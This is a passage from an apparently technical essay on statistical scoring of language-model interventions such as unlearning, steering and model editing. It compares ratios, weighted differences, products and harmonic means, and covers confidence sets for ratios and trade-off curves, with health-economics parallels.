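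The way the models were selected also favors the difference score. Che and colleagues saved eight versions of the model during each method's training and reported the one with the highest unlearning score. Selecting for the lowest $R$ instead might have led to different versions and a different ranking by $R$.

The best method depends on $\lambda$. With the figures above, PB&J has the highest weighted difference if $\lambda$ is below about 0.1, RR if it is between about 0.1 and 1.1, and ELM if it is higher. These cutoffs are rough because the figures are rounded. RR ranks first across a wide range of exchange rates, but the chosen rate of 1 is close to the top of that range.

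A constant exchange rate can also give odd results when the damage is severe. Grad Diff and TAR reduced the MT-Bench score from 0.78 to 0.13 and 0.12, and Che and colleagues report that these models often struggled with basic fluency. At $\lambda = 1$, both still got a higher single score than the unmodified model, though few developers would consider a barely coherent chatbot an improvement.

A difference score near zero is also ambiguous, because a method that barely changed the model can get the same score as one that removed its target but did equal damage elsewhere. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026) measured the selectivity of unlearning in image classifiers, in percentage points. Several existing methods scored near or below zero, which the paper attributes to either incomplete forgetting or damage to the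 classes meant to be kept.

A score can also combine subtraction and division. To choose which parameters to update, *Storage Is Not Strategy* takes the forgetting an update should cause, subtracts the larger of two kinds of predicted damage, and divides the result by the predicted change in neutral behavior.

### Multiplying what is gone by what is left

A product score uses final levels instead of changes. Let $U$ measure how completely the target is gone and $V$ how much general ability the model has, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* combines them as

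$$\text{S-Unlearning} = \bar U \cdot \bar V$$

where $\bar V$ is MMLU accuracy after the correction for chance described earlier, with negative values set to 0. The paper corrects WMDP accuracy in a similar way, and for toxicity $\bar U$ is 1 minus the measured toxicity. The correction matters because a model that guesses at random has forgotten everything and still gets 25% on MMLU. Its product would be 0.25 without the correction and is 0 with it. (The product is also the hypervolume of a single operating point.)

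An intervention that changes nothing still scores above 0. The four unmodified models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, scored 0.27 to 0.30 for hazardous knowledge and 0.32 to 0.43 for toxicity, so a product is hard to interpret without the unmodified model's score beside it. The paper's toxicity method raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.34 to 0.43, the same score as the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B. The paper's method for hazardous knowledge lowered Llama-3.1-8B from 0.29 to 0.00, presumably because general ability had fallen to chance.

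When the score is a product, the exchange rate between $\bar U$ and $\bar V$ varies. For small changes, one unit of $\bar U$ is worth $\bar V/\bar U$ units of $\bar V$, so additional forgetting counts most when the model has forgotten little and is otherwise capable. Suppose an intervention raises $\bar U$ from 0.4 to 0.8 and lowers $\bar V$ from 0.6 to 0.3. The product is 0.24 before and after, so by that score the intervention is no better than doing nothing. With equal weights, the gain in $\bar U$ minus the loss in $\bar V$ is $0.4 - 0.3 = 0.1$, so by that score the intervention is worthwhile.

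Applying the product to the WMDP and MMLU figures from Che and colleagues gives 0.47 for both RR and PB&J, 0.45 for ELM and 0.21 for the unmodified model. Grad Diff gets 0.36, well above the unmodified model, even though the model it produces can hardly hold a conversation. The product penalizes severe damage only if $V$ includes a test that detects it, and MMLU doesn't test fluency.

### Harmonic means

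The harmonic mean of two scores $U$ and $V$ is $2UV/(U+V)$. It is 0 if either score is 0, and the lower score has more influence on it than the higher one.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used a three-part version to compare ways of making Gemma-2 models bring a concept into their answers. A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept $c$, for relevance to the instruction $i$, and for fluency $f$. The score, which Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out in full, is

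$$H = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer with grades of 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5. An answer without the concept scores 0 even if its grades for fluency and relevance are both 2, whereas a plain average would give it 1.33. An unsteered model therefore scores close to 0, except on instructions where the concept would have come up anyway.

Researchers calculate $H$ for each answer and then average, which can give a very different result from averaging the grades first. Suppose half of a model's answers ignore the concept and the other half ignore the user, but all are otherwise perfect. Every answer scores 0, so the average is 0. Averaging the grades first gives 1, 1 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.2.

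Prompting had the highest average score, 0.89 out of 2, and the best steering method, ReFT-r1, had 0.54. Yang and colleagues later compared methods without an exchange rate and found that no steering method dominated their prompt on Gemma-2, so prompting's strong result does not seem to depend on the harmonic mean.

A combined score doesn't suit every question. Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether they had correctly labeled the internal features they used for steering. They used $H$ to measure the quality of the steering, but judged the labels by the concept grade alone, because $H$ also depends on how well the model writes and follows instructions. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports effect and damage separately, using the concept grade for effect and the harmonic mean of relevance and fluency for damage.

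Studies of model editing often use the harmonic mean too. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) uses it to combine the success rates on edited facts, rephrased versions of them, and facts about related subjects that should stay the same. It notes that the method MEND kept nearly all the related facts after 10,000 edits because it had left the model almost unchanged. The harmonic mean gives such a result a low score, though not necessarily 0. In *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025), an unedited GPT-2 XL succeeded on 9% of the edited facts, 22% of the rephrased ones and 100% of the related ones, for a combined score of 18%. One round of editing with the method MEMIT raised the score to 79%.

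A plain average gives an unedited model a much higher score than a harmonic mean does. In *Relation Also Knows* (2024), the combined score matches the plain average of four success rates, and it is 55.2 for the unedited model and 78.3 for MEMIT. A harmonic mean of the same rates would be 34.0 for the unedited model and 76.4 for MEMIT.

The three types of score compare as follows:

| Score | Formula | Side effect that one unit of intended effect is worth | Score for changing nothing |
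|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted difference | $\lambda E - C$ | $\lambda$, always | 0 |
| Product | $UV$ | $V/U$ | The starting value of $UV$ |
| Harmonic mean | $2UV/(U+V)$ | $(V/U)^2$ | The starting value, which is 0 if $U$ starts at 0 |

When $U$ is 0.4 and $V$ is 0.8, one more unit of intended effect is worth 2 units of side effect under the product and 4 under the harmonic mean. When $U$ and $V$ are equal, it is worth 1 unit under both. Researchers who use these formulas have therefore chosen an exchange rate, but readers have to work out the rate themselves.

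### Choosing a strength

A single score can also be used to choose how strongly to run each method. *AxBench* tried each steering method at 14 strengths and, for each concept, kept the strength with the highest $H$. This deals with unequal strengths without dividing or matching, because every method runs at the strength that scores best under the same exchange rate. *AxBench* chose the strength on five instructions and tested it on five others, so a lucky result on the first five could not inflate the final score.

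$R$ is not suitable for choosing among runs. Of the nine runs of the invented methods A and B in the previous section, B1 has the lowest $R$, but it removes only 5 points of knowledge. When damage grows faster than the intended effect, the weakest run always has the best ratio. By the weighted difference, the best run is B2, which removes 10 points, if $\lambda$ is 0.2, and A4, which removes 40, if $\lambda$ is 0.5.

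### Net benefit in health economics

Health economists have argued about the same choice for decades. Their traditional measure is the incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost of a treatment divided by the extra health it produces:

$$\text{ICER} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta E}$$

They usually measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year of perfect health or the equivalent. The ratio has the same form as $R$. A health service normally approves a treatment if its ratio is no higher than a threshold $\lambda$, the most the service will pay for a QALY.

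Stinnett and Mullahy (1998), in *Net Health Benefits*, proposed a different framework, partly because confidence intervals for ratios can be misleading. In units of money, net benefit is

$$\text{NB} = \lambda\,\Delta E - \Delta C$$

which is the weighted difference again. A medicine that adds half a QALY for £14,000 has a ratio of £28,000 per QALY. Its net benefit is −£1,500 if a QALY is worth £25,000 and £3,500 if a QALY is worth £35,000.

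When a treatment improves health, the cost-effectiveness ratio and net benefit agree on whether to approve it, but net benefit also reflects scale. O'Mahony (2020), in *Does Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Really Need to Abandon the Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratio*, describes two treatments with the same excessive ratio, one with small differences in cost and effect and the other with large ones. Their ratios make them look equally poor value, while net benefit shows that adopting the larger one would waste more.

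*HTA Agencies Need Evidence-Informed Deliberative Processes* criticizes another feature of the ratio, its assumption of linearity. The criticism also applies to net benefit with a fixed $\lambda$, which values every QALY equally and every pound equally. The scores of Grad Diff and TAR show what can go wrong when the same assumption is applied to a language model.

Paulden (2020), in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit*, considers reporting the ratio unnecessary. O'Mahony agrees that net benefit has important advantages but would report both. Analysts can calculate a ratio without first settling on a threshold, and readers can compare the ratio with their own threshold. Net benefit has the threshold built in, so readers with a different one need a new calculation. O'Mahony recalls American studies in which treatments costing well over $100,000 per QALY counted as cost-effective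 because the assumed threshold was $200,000.

### Who sets the exchange rate?

The main objection to a single score is that $\lambda$ is a value judgment. Experiments can measure how much hazardous knowledge and general ability a model has lost, but they can't determine how much general ability is worth losing to remove a given amount of hazardous knowledge. A researcher could also choose $\lambda$ after seeing the results to make a favored method win.

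British medicines policy shows how political the choice of exchange rate can be. The government decided to raise the threshold range used by NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the National Health Service, from £20,000–£30,000 per QALY to £25,000–£35,000 from April 2026. NICE (2025) estimated that the change would let it recommend three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) calls the threshold "a matter of public policy" and gives ministers the power to set it, while leaving NICE in charge of its other methods. Many respondents to the consultation objected to political interference.

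Chile has no official cost-effectiveness threshold, so *Cost-effectiveness of early intervention in psychosis in Latin America* used a benchmark of one to three times national income per person. It also tested lower values because critics consider that benchmark too generous. The World Health Organization now recommends showing results for a range of thresholds, according to *Economic evaluation of disease elimination*. Researchers comparing unlearning methods could do the same, as with the ranges of $\lambda$ for PB&J, RR and ELM above.

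Supporters of a stated rate can reply that ranking by $R$ also involves a value judgment, but leaves it unstated. PB&J ranks above RR on $R$, and anyone who prefers PB&J must think that removing another 0.05 of hazardous accuracy isn't worth losing 0.005 of utility, which implies a $\lambda$ below 0.1. Using the rounded figures, a weighted difference puts all eight methods in the same order as $R$ only if $\lambda$ is between about 0.08 and 0.1. At such a rate, five of the eight would be worse than leaving the model alone. Someone seriously worried about biological weapons would probably reject that rate if they saw it written down.

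Often no single exchange rate $\lambda$ can reproduce the ranking by $R$. Among the invented runs, A1 and A4 have the same $R$, but they are equally good only if $\lambda$ is exactly 0.2. B1 has a better $R$ than B2, but is the better choice only if $\lambda$ is below 0.15. So a person who ranks by $R$ applies different exchange rates to different pairs of methods.

Equal weights are no more neutral than any other choice. In the earlier chatbot example, one harmful answer was as bad as $k$ wrongful refusals, and a share $p$ of requests was harmful. Converting $k$ into an exchange rate between the two percentages gives

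$$\lambda = \frac{k\,p}{1-p}$$

One possible score is the fall in the harmful-compliance rate minus the rise in the over-refusal rate, weighted equally. With this score, one harmful answer counts as much as 999 wrongful refusals if one request in a thousand is harmful, but only as much as 9 if one in ten is.

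## When the intended effect is close to zero

Suppose a method has a side effect of 1 point, and its measured intended effect falls from 0.1 points to −0.1. With an exchange rate of 0.5, the weighted difference only changes from −0.95 to −1.05, but $R$ changes from 10 to −10. Errors of 0.2 points are common in tests of language models, so when the intended effect is this small, $R$ can take almost any value.

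### Why a noisy ratio has no average

With enough test questions, the errors in a measured effect roughly follow a normal distribution. Suppose a method has a true intended effect of 2 points and a true side effect of 1 point, so $R$ is 0.5. If the standard error of the intended effect is 1.5 points, then across many repeated tests the measured intended effect would be negative about 9% of the time and within 0.2 points of zero about 4% of the time. In that 4%, dividing a side effect of 1 point by the measured intended effect gives an $R$ above 5 or below −5.

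More repeats don't average these extreme values away. Let $f(x)$ be the probability density of the measured intended effect, which for a normal distribution is above zero at $x = 0$. Measurements between two small positive values $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ contribute to the average of $1/x$ an amount

$$\int_{\delta}^{\varepsilon} \frac{f(x)}{x}\,dx \approx f(0)\,\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

which grows without limit as $\delta$ approaches zero. A measurement between 0.05 and 0.1 is about half as likely as one between 0.1 and 0.2, but its reciprocal is twice as large, so the two bands contribute equally. There is an endless series of such bands, each half as wide as the last, and their total is infinite. The measurements just below zero add up to minus infinity in the same way. The ratio therefore has no mean, and it has no variance either.

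Strictly, this holds for any normally distributed denominator, even one with a mean of 20 and a standard error of 1.5. But zero is then more than 13 standard errors from the mean, so nobody will ever see a measurement near it. In *Ratios*, a guide for experimental researchers, Franz (2007) accepts "pseudo" values for the mean and variance here, which leave out denominators close to zero.

The worst case is a method that does nothing. If both true effects are zero and the errors are independent and normal, $R$ follows the Cauchy distribution. The average of many independent Cauchy draws varies exactly as much as a single draw, so averaging $R$ over a hundred behaviors that a method failed to change would be no more informative than using $R$ for one of them.

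### Fieller's confidence set

The usual 95% interval, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, makes little sense for a quantity whose variance is undefined. The statistician E. C. Fieller developed an alternative between the 1930s and the 1950s, which leaves the division until the last step.

Let $\hat E$ and $\hat C$ be the measured effects, $s_E$ and $s_C$ their standard errors, and $s_{CE}$ the covariance of their errors. Pick any candidate value $r$ for the true ratio. If $r$ is correct, then $\hat C - r\hat E$ has a mean of zero, and since it is a combination of normal variables, it is normal too. Dividing it by its own standard error gives

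$$T(r) = \frac{\hat C - r\hat E}{\sqrt{s_C^2 - 2r\,s_{CE} + r^2 s_E^2}}$$

The 95% confidence set contains every $r$ for which $T(r)$ lies between $-q$ and $q$, where $q$ is 1.96 for large samples. Squaring and rearranging turns this condition into a quadratic inequality:

$$(\hat E^2 - q^2 s_E^2)\,r^2 - 2(\hat C\hat E - q^2 s_{CE})\,r + (\hat C^2 - q^2 s_C^2) \le 0$$

Suppose that $\hat E$ is 20 with a standard error of 1.5, $\hat C$ is 10 with a standard error of 1, and the errors are independent. The inequality becomes $391.4r^2 - 400r + 96.2 \le 0$, which holds for $r$ between about 0.39 and 0.64. If $\hat E$ is 2 and $\hat C$ is 1, with the same standard errors, $R$ is still 0.5, but the inequality becomes $-4.64r^2 - 4r - 2.84 \le 0$, which holds for every $r$. Even a true ratio of 100 fits the data, because $\hat C - 100\hat E$ is −199 with a standard error of about 150, only 1.3 standard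 errors from zero.

A third outcome is possible when the side effect is clear but the intended effect is not.

| $\hat E$ (standard error 1.5) | $\hat C$ (standard error 1) | $R$ | 95% confidence set for $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Every number |
| 2 | 10 | 5 | Below −10.6 or above 1.96 |

The last set follows from the measurements, although it looks strange. The method clearly did damage, and its intended effect was either slightly negative or positive but fairly small. *On Some Problems of Confidence Region Construction* (2021) points out that such a set is not illogical, and that inverting the ratio produces an ordinary interval. Here the interval for $E/C$ runs from −0.09 to 0.51.

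*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) gives a geometric version. On a graph of side effect against intended effect, $R$ is the slope of the line from the origin to the operating point, and an ellipse around that point represents its error. If the ellipse does not reach the vertical axis, the limits for $R$ are the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch the ellipse. If it crosses the vertical axis, the set is unbounded, and if it contains the origin, no slope is ruled out. So $R$ has a bounded 95% set only when the intended effect is significantly different from zero at the 5% level, which in these examples means at least 2.94 points.

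The independence assumption also matters. If the standard errors come from repeated training runs, a run that happens to be stronger will often have both a larger intended effect and a larger side effect. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, the first set narrows to between 0.44 and 0.56, but the second is still the whole number line.

### What a negative ratio means

Either effect can be negative. A negative intended effect means the method moved its target the wrong way, and a negative side effect means it improved something else.

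| Outcome | $E$ | $C$ | $R = C/E$ | $E/C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target improves, the rest gets worse | 10 | 2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Target improves, the rest improves | 10 | −2 | −0.2 | −5 |
| Target gets worse, the rest gets worse | −10 | 2 | −0.2 | −5 |
| Target gets worse, the rest improves | −10 | −2 | 0.2 | 5 |

The best and worst outcomes have the same ratio, in either form. A method that backfired can also tie with an ordinary success.

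When a method backfires, larger side effects improve its ratio. Suppose three methods each move the target 5 points the wrong way, with side effects of 1, 10 and 50 points. Their values of $E/C$ are −5, −0.5 and −0.1. Higher is supposed to be better, so the method with the largest side effects ranks first. It also ranks first under $R$, where the values are −0.2, −2 and −10 and lower is supposed to be better.

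Researchers can avoid these mistakes by checking the signs of the intended effect and the side effect before dividing, and ranking by ratio only methods where both are positive. They don't need a ratio to recommend a method that improves its target and everything else. Net benefit and other weighted differences don't have this problem, because a harmful intended effect always lowers them.

### The ratios in SteeringSafety

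*SteeringSafety*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, includes a large table of ratios, and both problems affect how to read it. The benchmark tests five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of the methods, DIM and ACE, remove a direction from the model's internal activity, while CAA, PCA and LAT add one. It applies them to suppress refusals and to reduce two kinds of hallucination (contradicting a supplied text and inventing facts) and two kinds of demographic bias. It then measures the results on 18 datasets covering nine areas of safety, including flattery of the user, reasoning and moral judgment.

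For each method, they tried a range of layers and, if the method adds a direction, coefficients from −3 to 3. They discarded any combination that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence above 0.1, then kept the one that did best on a validation set.

The benchmark has two metrics. If $y_d$ is the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$ and $y_d'$ is the steered model's score, both between 0 and 1, then

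$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{target}} \frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{d\,\in\,\text{other}} (y_d' - y_d)^2}$$

where $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of target and other datasets. Effectiveness is the share of the gap to a perfect score that steering closed. Entanglement is the typical size of the change in everything else, in either direction.

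The researchers do not divide by the remaining gap when calculating entanglement, because the other datasets have very different baselines, which also vary by model. Dividing this way would make a 1-point change from a baseline of 99% count as much as a 100-point change from a baseline of 0%, although the first hardly matters in practice. They prefer absolute changes, which readers can judge directly.

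This is a good argument against dividing by the baseline gap, but it doesn't apply to dividing by the intended effect. The baseline gap is different for every dataset, so dividing by it changes how much each side effect counts relative to the others. The intended effect is one number for the whole run. Dividing by it leaves the side effects in the same proportions and adjusts only for how much the run achieved. The researchers in fact publish a table of effectiveness divided by entanglement, a form of $E/C$, for which higher is better. These are its columns for hallucination and bias:

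| Method | Hallucination: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| CAA | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
| DIM | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| LAT | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |
| PCA | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |

LAT has the highest bias ratios, 7.05 in Gemma and 8.37 in Qwen, but the researchers note that its effectiveness is low. No method closed as much as 20% of the gap on bias. With effectiveness below 20%, a ratio of 8.37 implies entanglement below 2.4 points. ACE's ratio for suppressing refusals in Qwen is only a little higher, at 9.68, although ACE closed more than half of the gap on refusals. Someone who needs a large reduction in bias would learn little from LAT's ratio.

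The definition of effectiveness also makes steering against bias look better. A gain of 3 points closes 20% of the gap if the model started at 85%, but only 5% if it started at 40%. With equal entanglement, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement is four times as high in the first case. The models started with high scores on bias, so small gains and small errors both have a large effect on measured effectiveness. The bias test BBQ has 1,000 questions. If steering changes 5% of the answers, the standard error of the net change is about 0.7 points, which becomes 4.7 points of effectiveness when the model starts at 85%. Closing 9% of the gap would then be barely distinguishable from closing none.

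In Gemma, four of the five hallucination ratios are negative. Entanglement can't be negative, so these methods must have made hallucination worse on average. LAT has the best of the four ratios, −0.31, and ACE the worst, −0.96. LAT may have worsened hallucination less, or it may have changed other behaviors more. If both methods had an effectiveness of −2%, for instance, entanglement would be 2.1 points for ACE and 6.5 for LAT.

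Some ratios also change sign between sizes of the same model. For DIM on bias, the ratio is −2.75 in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, 0.54 in the 3-billion version and 6.88 in the 7-billion version. For DIM on hallucination, the ratios at those sizes are 1.20, −1.89 and 0.49. The researchers emphasize that the best method was often the same at different sizes, and LAT has the best bias ratio in all three. That is reasonable evidence for LAT's rank, but the values vary too much to carry over from one size to another. The ratios have no confidence intervals, so it is unclear how much of this variation is noise.

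Because entanglement squares every change, it counts improvements as side effects. PCA reduced hallucination in Llama and improved some social behaviors at the same time, and those improvements lowered its ratio. To deal with this, the researchers split entanglement into harmful and beneficial parts:

$$\text{entanglement}^2 = \text{harm}^2 + \text{benefit}^2$$

Excluding political views, where neither direction is better, 515 of the 990 changes were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were exactly zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84.3% of the total squared change, so treating entanglement as damage is usually fair. It is less fair in some cases, such as steering against bias, where only 52% of the squared change in hallucination was harmful.

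### Remedies and their costs

Some researchers add a constant to the denominator. A tiny one, like the $10^{-8}$ in the Editing Precision Ratio of He and colleagues, leaves the instability near zero untouched. A larger constant makes the ratio more stable but changes the ranking. Suppose that a strong method has effects of 20 and 10 points, a weak one has effects of 2 and 1, and a third does nothing. With 1 point added to the denominator:

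| Method | $C/(E+1)$, lower is better | $E/(C+1)$, higher is better |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.48 | 1.82 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The strong and weak methods have the same $R$, but the first formula ranks the weak one higher and the second ranks the strong one higher. Doing nothing gets the best possible score on the first formula and the worst of the three scores on the second. The choice of 1 point is also arbitrary, and if the intended effect can be negative, $C/(E+1)$ is still unstable, but near $E = -1$ instead of near $E = 0$.

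A minimum-effect threshold leaves out any method whose intended effect is too small to divide by. Yang and colleagues omit methods with gains below 0.1 from a ratio that measures how well steering carries over to other languages. Ong and colleagues' validity test is also a threshold, because it requires a significant self-effect. If they had published $R$, between 15 and 20 of their 67 directions in each model would have had no value. A threshold can therefore make an unreliable method look better than it is. The ratio for a method that works on only 10 of 67 behaviors would be based on those 10 alone, and readers wouldn't know about the failures unless the researchers also reported how many behaviors they dropped.

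Reporting ratios only when the intended effect is statistically significant biases them. In the example with a true intended effect of 2 points and a standard error of 1.5, only about 27% of tests would show a significant positive effect, and their estimates would average 3.85 points. Dividing the true side effect of 1 point by 3.85 gives 0.26, about half the true $R$. Franz similarly warns about reporting a ratio only when its confidence interval is bounded, because the chance that such intervals contain the true value can be arbitrarily low. Researchers can avoid the bias by applying the threshold to one half of the test questions and calculating the ratio on the other half, but halving the data makes the standard errors about 40% larger.

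Bounded shares, such as the $E/(E+C)$ score of Qiao and colleagues, keep one bad measurement from dominating an average, but measurement error can still change the score a lot. If the side effect $C$ is 1 and the intended effect $E$ is 2 with a standard error of 1.5, the share ranges from 0.33 to 0.78 within one standard error of $E$. Counting negative intended effects as zero also hides how badly a method backfired, and it inflates the average, as it did for their random-target control. With the same standard error and a side effect of exactly 1 point, a method with no true intended effect would score about 0.23 on average. The share is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if $C$ is the absolute size of the change, which means that improvements elsewhere count against a method, as they do in entanglement.

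When a study covers many behaviors or prompts, researchers can average the effects before dividing. Suppose a method has a side effect of 2 points on each of three behaviors and intended effects of 10, 8 and 0.1 points. The three ratios are 0.2, 0.25 and 20, and their average is 6.8. The ratio of the averages is 0.33. Franz simulated both approaches and found that averages of individual ratios vary much more than ratios of averages and are often biased. Their confidence intervals became less accurate when the sample grew from 20 pairs of measurements to 500, because a larger sample shrinks the interval around a biased value. Discarding the most extreme ratios made the average less variable but did not remove the bias.

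Behaviors with large intended effects dominate the ratio of averages, so the 0.33 above doesn't show that the method failed on one behavior in three. The ratio can also be unstable if the average intended effect is close to zero.

A confidence interval leaves the ratio as it is and shows how uncertain it is. The simplest formula treats the ratio as a straight-line function of the two effects near their measured values. For independent errors it is

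$$R \pm q\,|R|\sqrt{\frac{s_E^2}{\hat E^2} + \frac{s_C^2}{\hat C^2}}$$

In the example with effects of 20 and 10 points, the formula gives 0.38 to 0.62, close to Fieller's 0.39 to 0.64. With effects of 2 and 1 points, it gives −0.73 to 1.73, even though the data are consistent with every ratio. Franz recommends the formula only when the standard error of the denominator is less than a third of its mean. In one published experiment Franz reanalyzed, the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while the other methods Franz applied all gave upper limits below 10.

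*On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming normal errors. Its guarantee for an interval centered on the measured ratio holds only up to a confidence level of roughly $1 - 2(s_E/E)^2$. That level is about 98.9% when $E$ is 20, but the formula gives no usable level when $E$ is 2. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so other intervals might do better.

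The bootstrap is another common choice. Researchers draw many random samples from their own data, with replacement, recalculate the ratio each time, and take the middle 95% of the results. This works well when the intended effect is clearly different from zero. Near zero it fails, like the simple formula, because its limits are always finite. Statisticians have proved that if a method can't produce unbounded sets, its intervals may contain the true ratio far less often than they should. A version by the statistician Hwang avoids this problem by resampling $T$ instead of the ratio and then solving Fieller's quadratic. It handles skewed data better than Fieller's own method. With fewer than 15 observations, though, its intervals contain the true ratio slightly less often than intended, and few unlearning studies repeat their training that many times.

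Readers who have only the published effects and their standard errors can use a cruder method, which von Luxburg and Franz justify. They calculate a 97.5% interval for each effect, then take the smallest and largest ratios that the two intervals allow. If the interval for the intended effect includes zero, the range of ratios is unbounded. For an intended effect of 20 points and a side effect of 10, the method gives a range of 0.33 to 0.74. This is about 60% wider than Fieller's set, but the method needs no assumption about how the errors are correlated.

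A valid interval may show only that the data can't determine the ratio. To measure effects of 2 and 1 points with the same relative precision as effects of 20 and 10, researchers would need standard errors a tenth as large, which takes about 100 times as many test questions. Running the method at a higher strength requires far fewer test questions, but the result describes the weaker run only if $R$ is the same at both strengths.

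## Whether side effects grow in proportion to the intended effect

As with the invented methods A and B, $R$ is the same at every strength only if a method's trade-off curve is a straight line through the origin. On any other curve, the published $R$ depends partly on which run the researchers chose.

### Three curve shapes

Damage may grow in proportion to the intended effect or with its square, or a method may have a fixed cost, $F$, that it incurs even at low strength. With $k$ as a constant, dividing each formula for $C$ by $E$ gives the ratio:

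| Damage | $C$ | $R = C/E$ | As the intervention weakens, $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | $kE$ | $k$ | stays the same |
| Quadratic | $kE^2$ | $kE$ | falls toward zero |
| Fixed cost plus proportional | $F + kE$ | $k + F/E$ | rises without limit |

If damage is quadratic, a team could make $R$ as low as it liked by applying its method more weakly. A fixed loss instead favors stronger runs. Suppose retraining a model lowers its ability by 2 points however little its behavior changes, plus 0.05 points for each point of intended effect. $R$ is then 0.25 at an intended effect of 10 points and 0.10 at 40, so the stronger run looks better even though the method is the same.

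For a smooth curve of any shape,

$$\frac{dR}{dE} = \frac{1}{E}\left(\frac{dC}{dE} - R\right)$$

so $R$ rises wherever the next point of intended effect costs more than the average point so far, and falls wherever it costs less.

### When the ratio prefers the worse method

Suppose that two methods, X and Y, both do damage $C$ that grows with the square of the intended effect $E$, with $C = 0.01E^2$ for X and $C = 0.005E^2$ for Y. Y does half as much damage as X at every effect size. One team uses X to produce a small effect, and another uses Y to produce a large one.

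| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Intended effect in the published run | 10 | 40 |
| Side effect in the published run | 1 | 8 |
| $R$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Side effect if run at $E = 10$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Side effect if run at $E = 40$ | 16 | 8 |

Ranking by $R$ puts X ahead of Y, even though X is the worse method. Ranking by the raw side effect also puts X first, and by a wider margin, because Y's side effect is eight times as large as X's but its ratio is only twice as large. Dividing by the intended effect only partly corrects for strength here. Dividing by $E^2$ would give 0.01 for X and 0.005 for Y, which correctly ranks Y as the better method.

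Dividing by the intended effect overcorrects when part of the side effect is fixed. Suppose one method's side effect is $2 + 0.05E$ and another's is $1 + 0.05E$, where $E$ is the intended effect, so the second does 1 point less damage at any given $E$. If researchers run the first at $E = 40$ and the second at $E = 10$, the side effects are 4 points and 1.5 points, and the second method correctly looks better. The ratios are 0.10 and 0.15, which wrongly make the first method look better.

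If researchers knew that damage grew as $E^p$, they could divide the damage by $E^p$. In theory, $p = 2$ for KL divergence when steering is weak, which is why its square root was useful in the comparisons at a fixed divergence. For most other side effects, researchers would have to estimate $p$ from runs at several strengths, and those runs would already give a trade-off curve.

### Why damage often starts out quadratic

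Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, derived bounds on both effects of steering. They score alignment from −1, when every answer is misaligned, to 1, when every answer is aligned. If the model starts at $B_0$ and the steering vector separates aligned from misaligned answers, then at strength $s$

$$\text{alignment} \ge \tanh(as + \operatorname{arctanh} B_0)$$

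where $a$ depends on the model and the vector. This curve is S-shaped and nearly straight in the middle. They define helpfulness as the probability of a correct answer to an unrelated question. Without two factors that loosen the bound, their result is

$$\text{helpfulness} \le \frac{P_0}{P_0 + (1-P_0)(1 + \kappa s^2)}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability before steering and $\kappa$ measures how much steering disturbs unrelated answers. Near $s = 0$, the loss grows with $s^2$.

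The square comes from the assumption that steering shifts the scores of unrelated answers at random. Some wrong answers gain and others lose, and for weak steering these changes roughly cancel. But the model converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function, so raising a wrong answer's score adds more probability than lowering it by the same amount removes. The difference grows with the square of the shift.

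Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B away from harmful and racist answers, and steered its chat version toward them. They also tested both models on parts of MMLU and on coding problems, and the results followed both predicted shapes. At a strength of 2.5, every behavior score had changed sign, while helpfulness had fallen only modestly. The constants agreed less well, since the alignment curves implied values of $a$ between 0.5 and 3, but direct measurements of the models' internal activity gave 0.1 to 0.4.

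If the intended effect $E$ is proportional to $s$ and the damage $C$ is proportional to $s^2$, then $C$ is proportional to $E^2$, as for X and Y. The S-shape complicates this. The table below treats the bounds as exact. It assumes $a = 1$, $\kappa = 0.125$ and a model that answers 60% of unrelated questions correctly. The intended effect is the rise in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points.

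| Strength | Ability lost | $E$, starting at 25% aligned | $R$ | $E$, starting at 1% aligned | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 22.5 | 0.03 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 2.9 | 46.1 | 0.06 | 5.9 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 69.8 | 0.14 | 34.5 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 74.9 | 0.36 | 95.8 | 0.28 |

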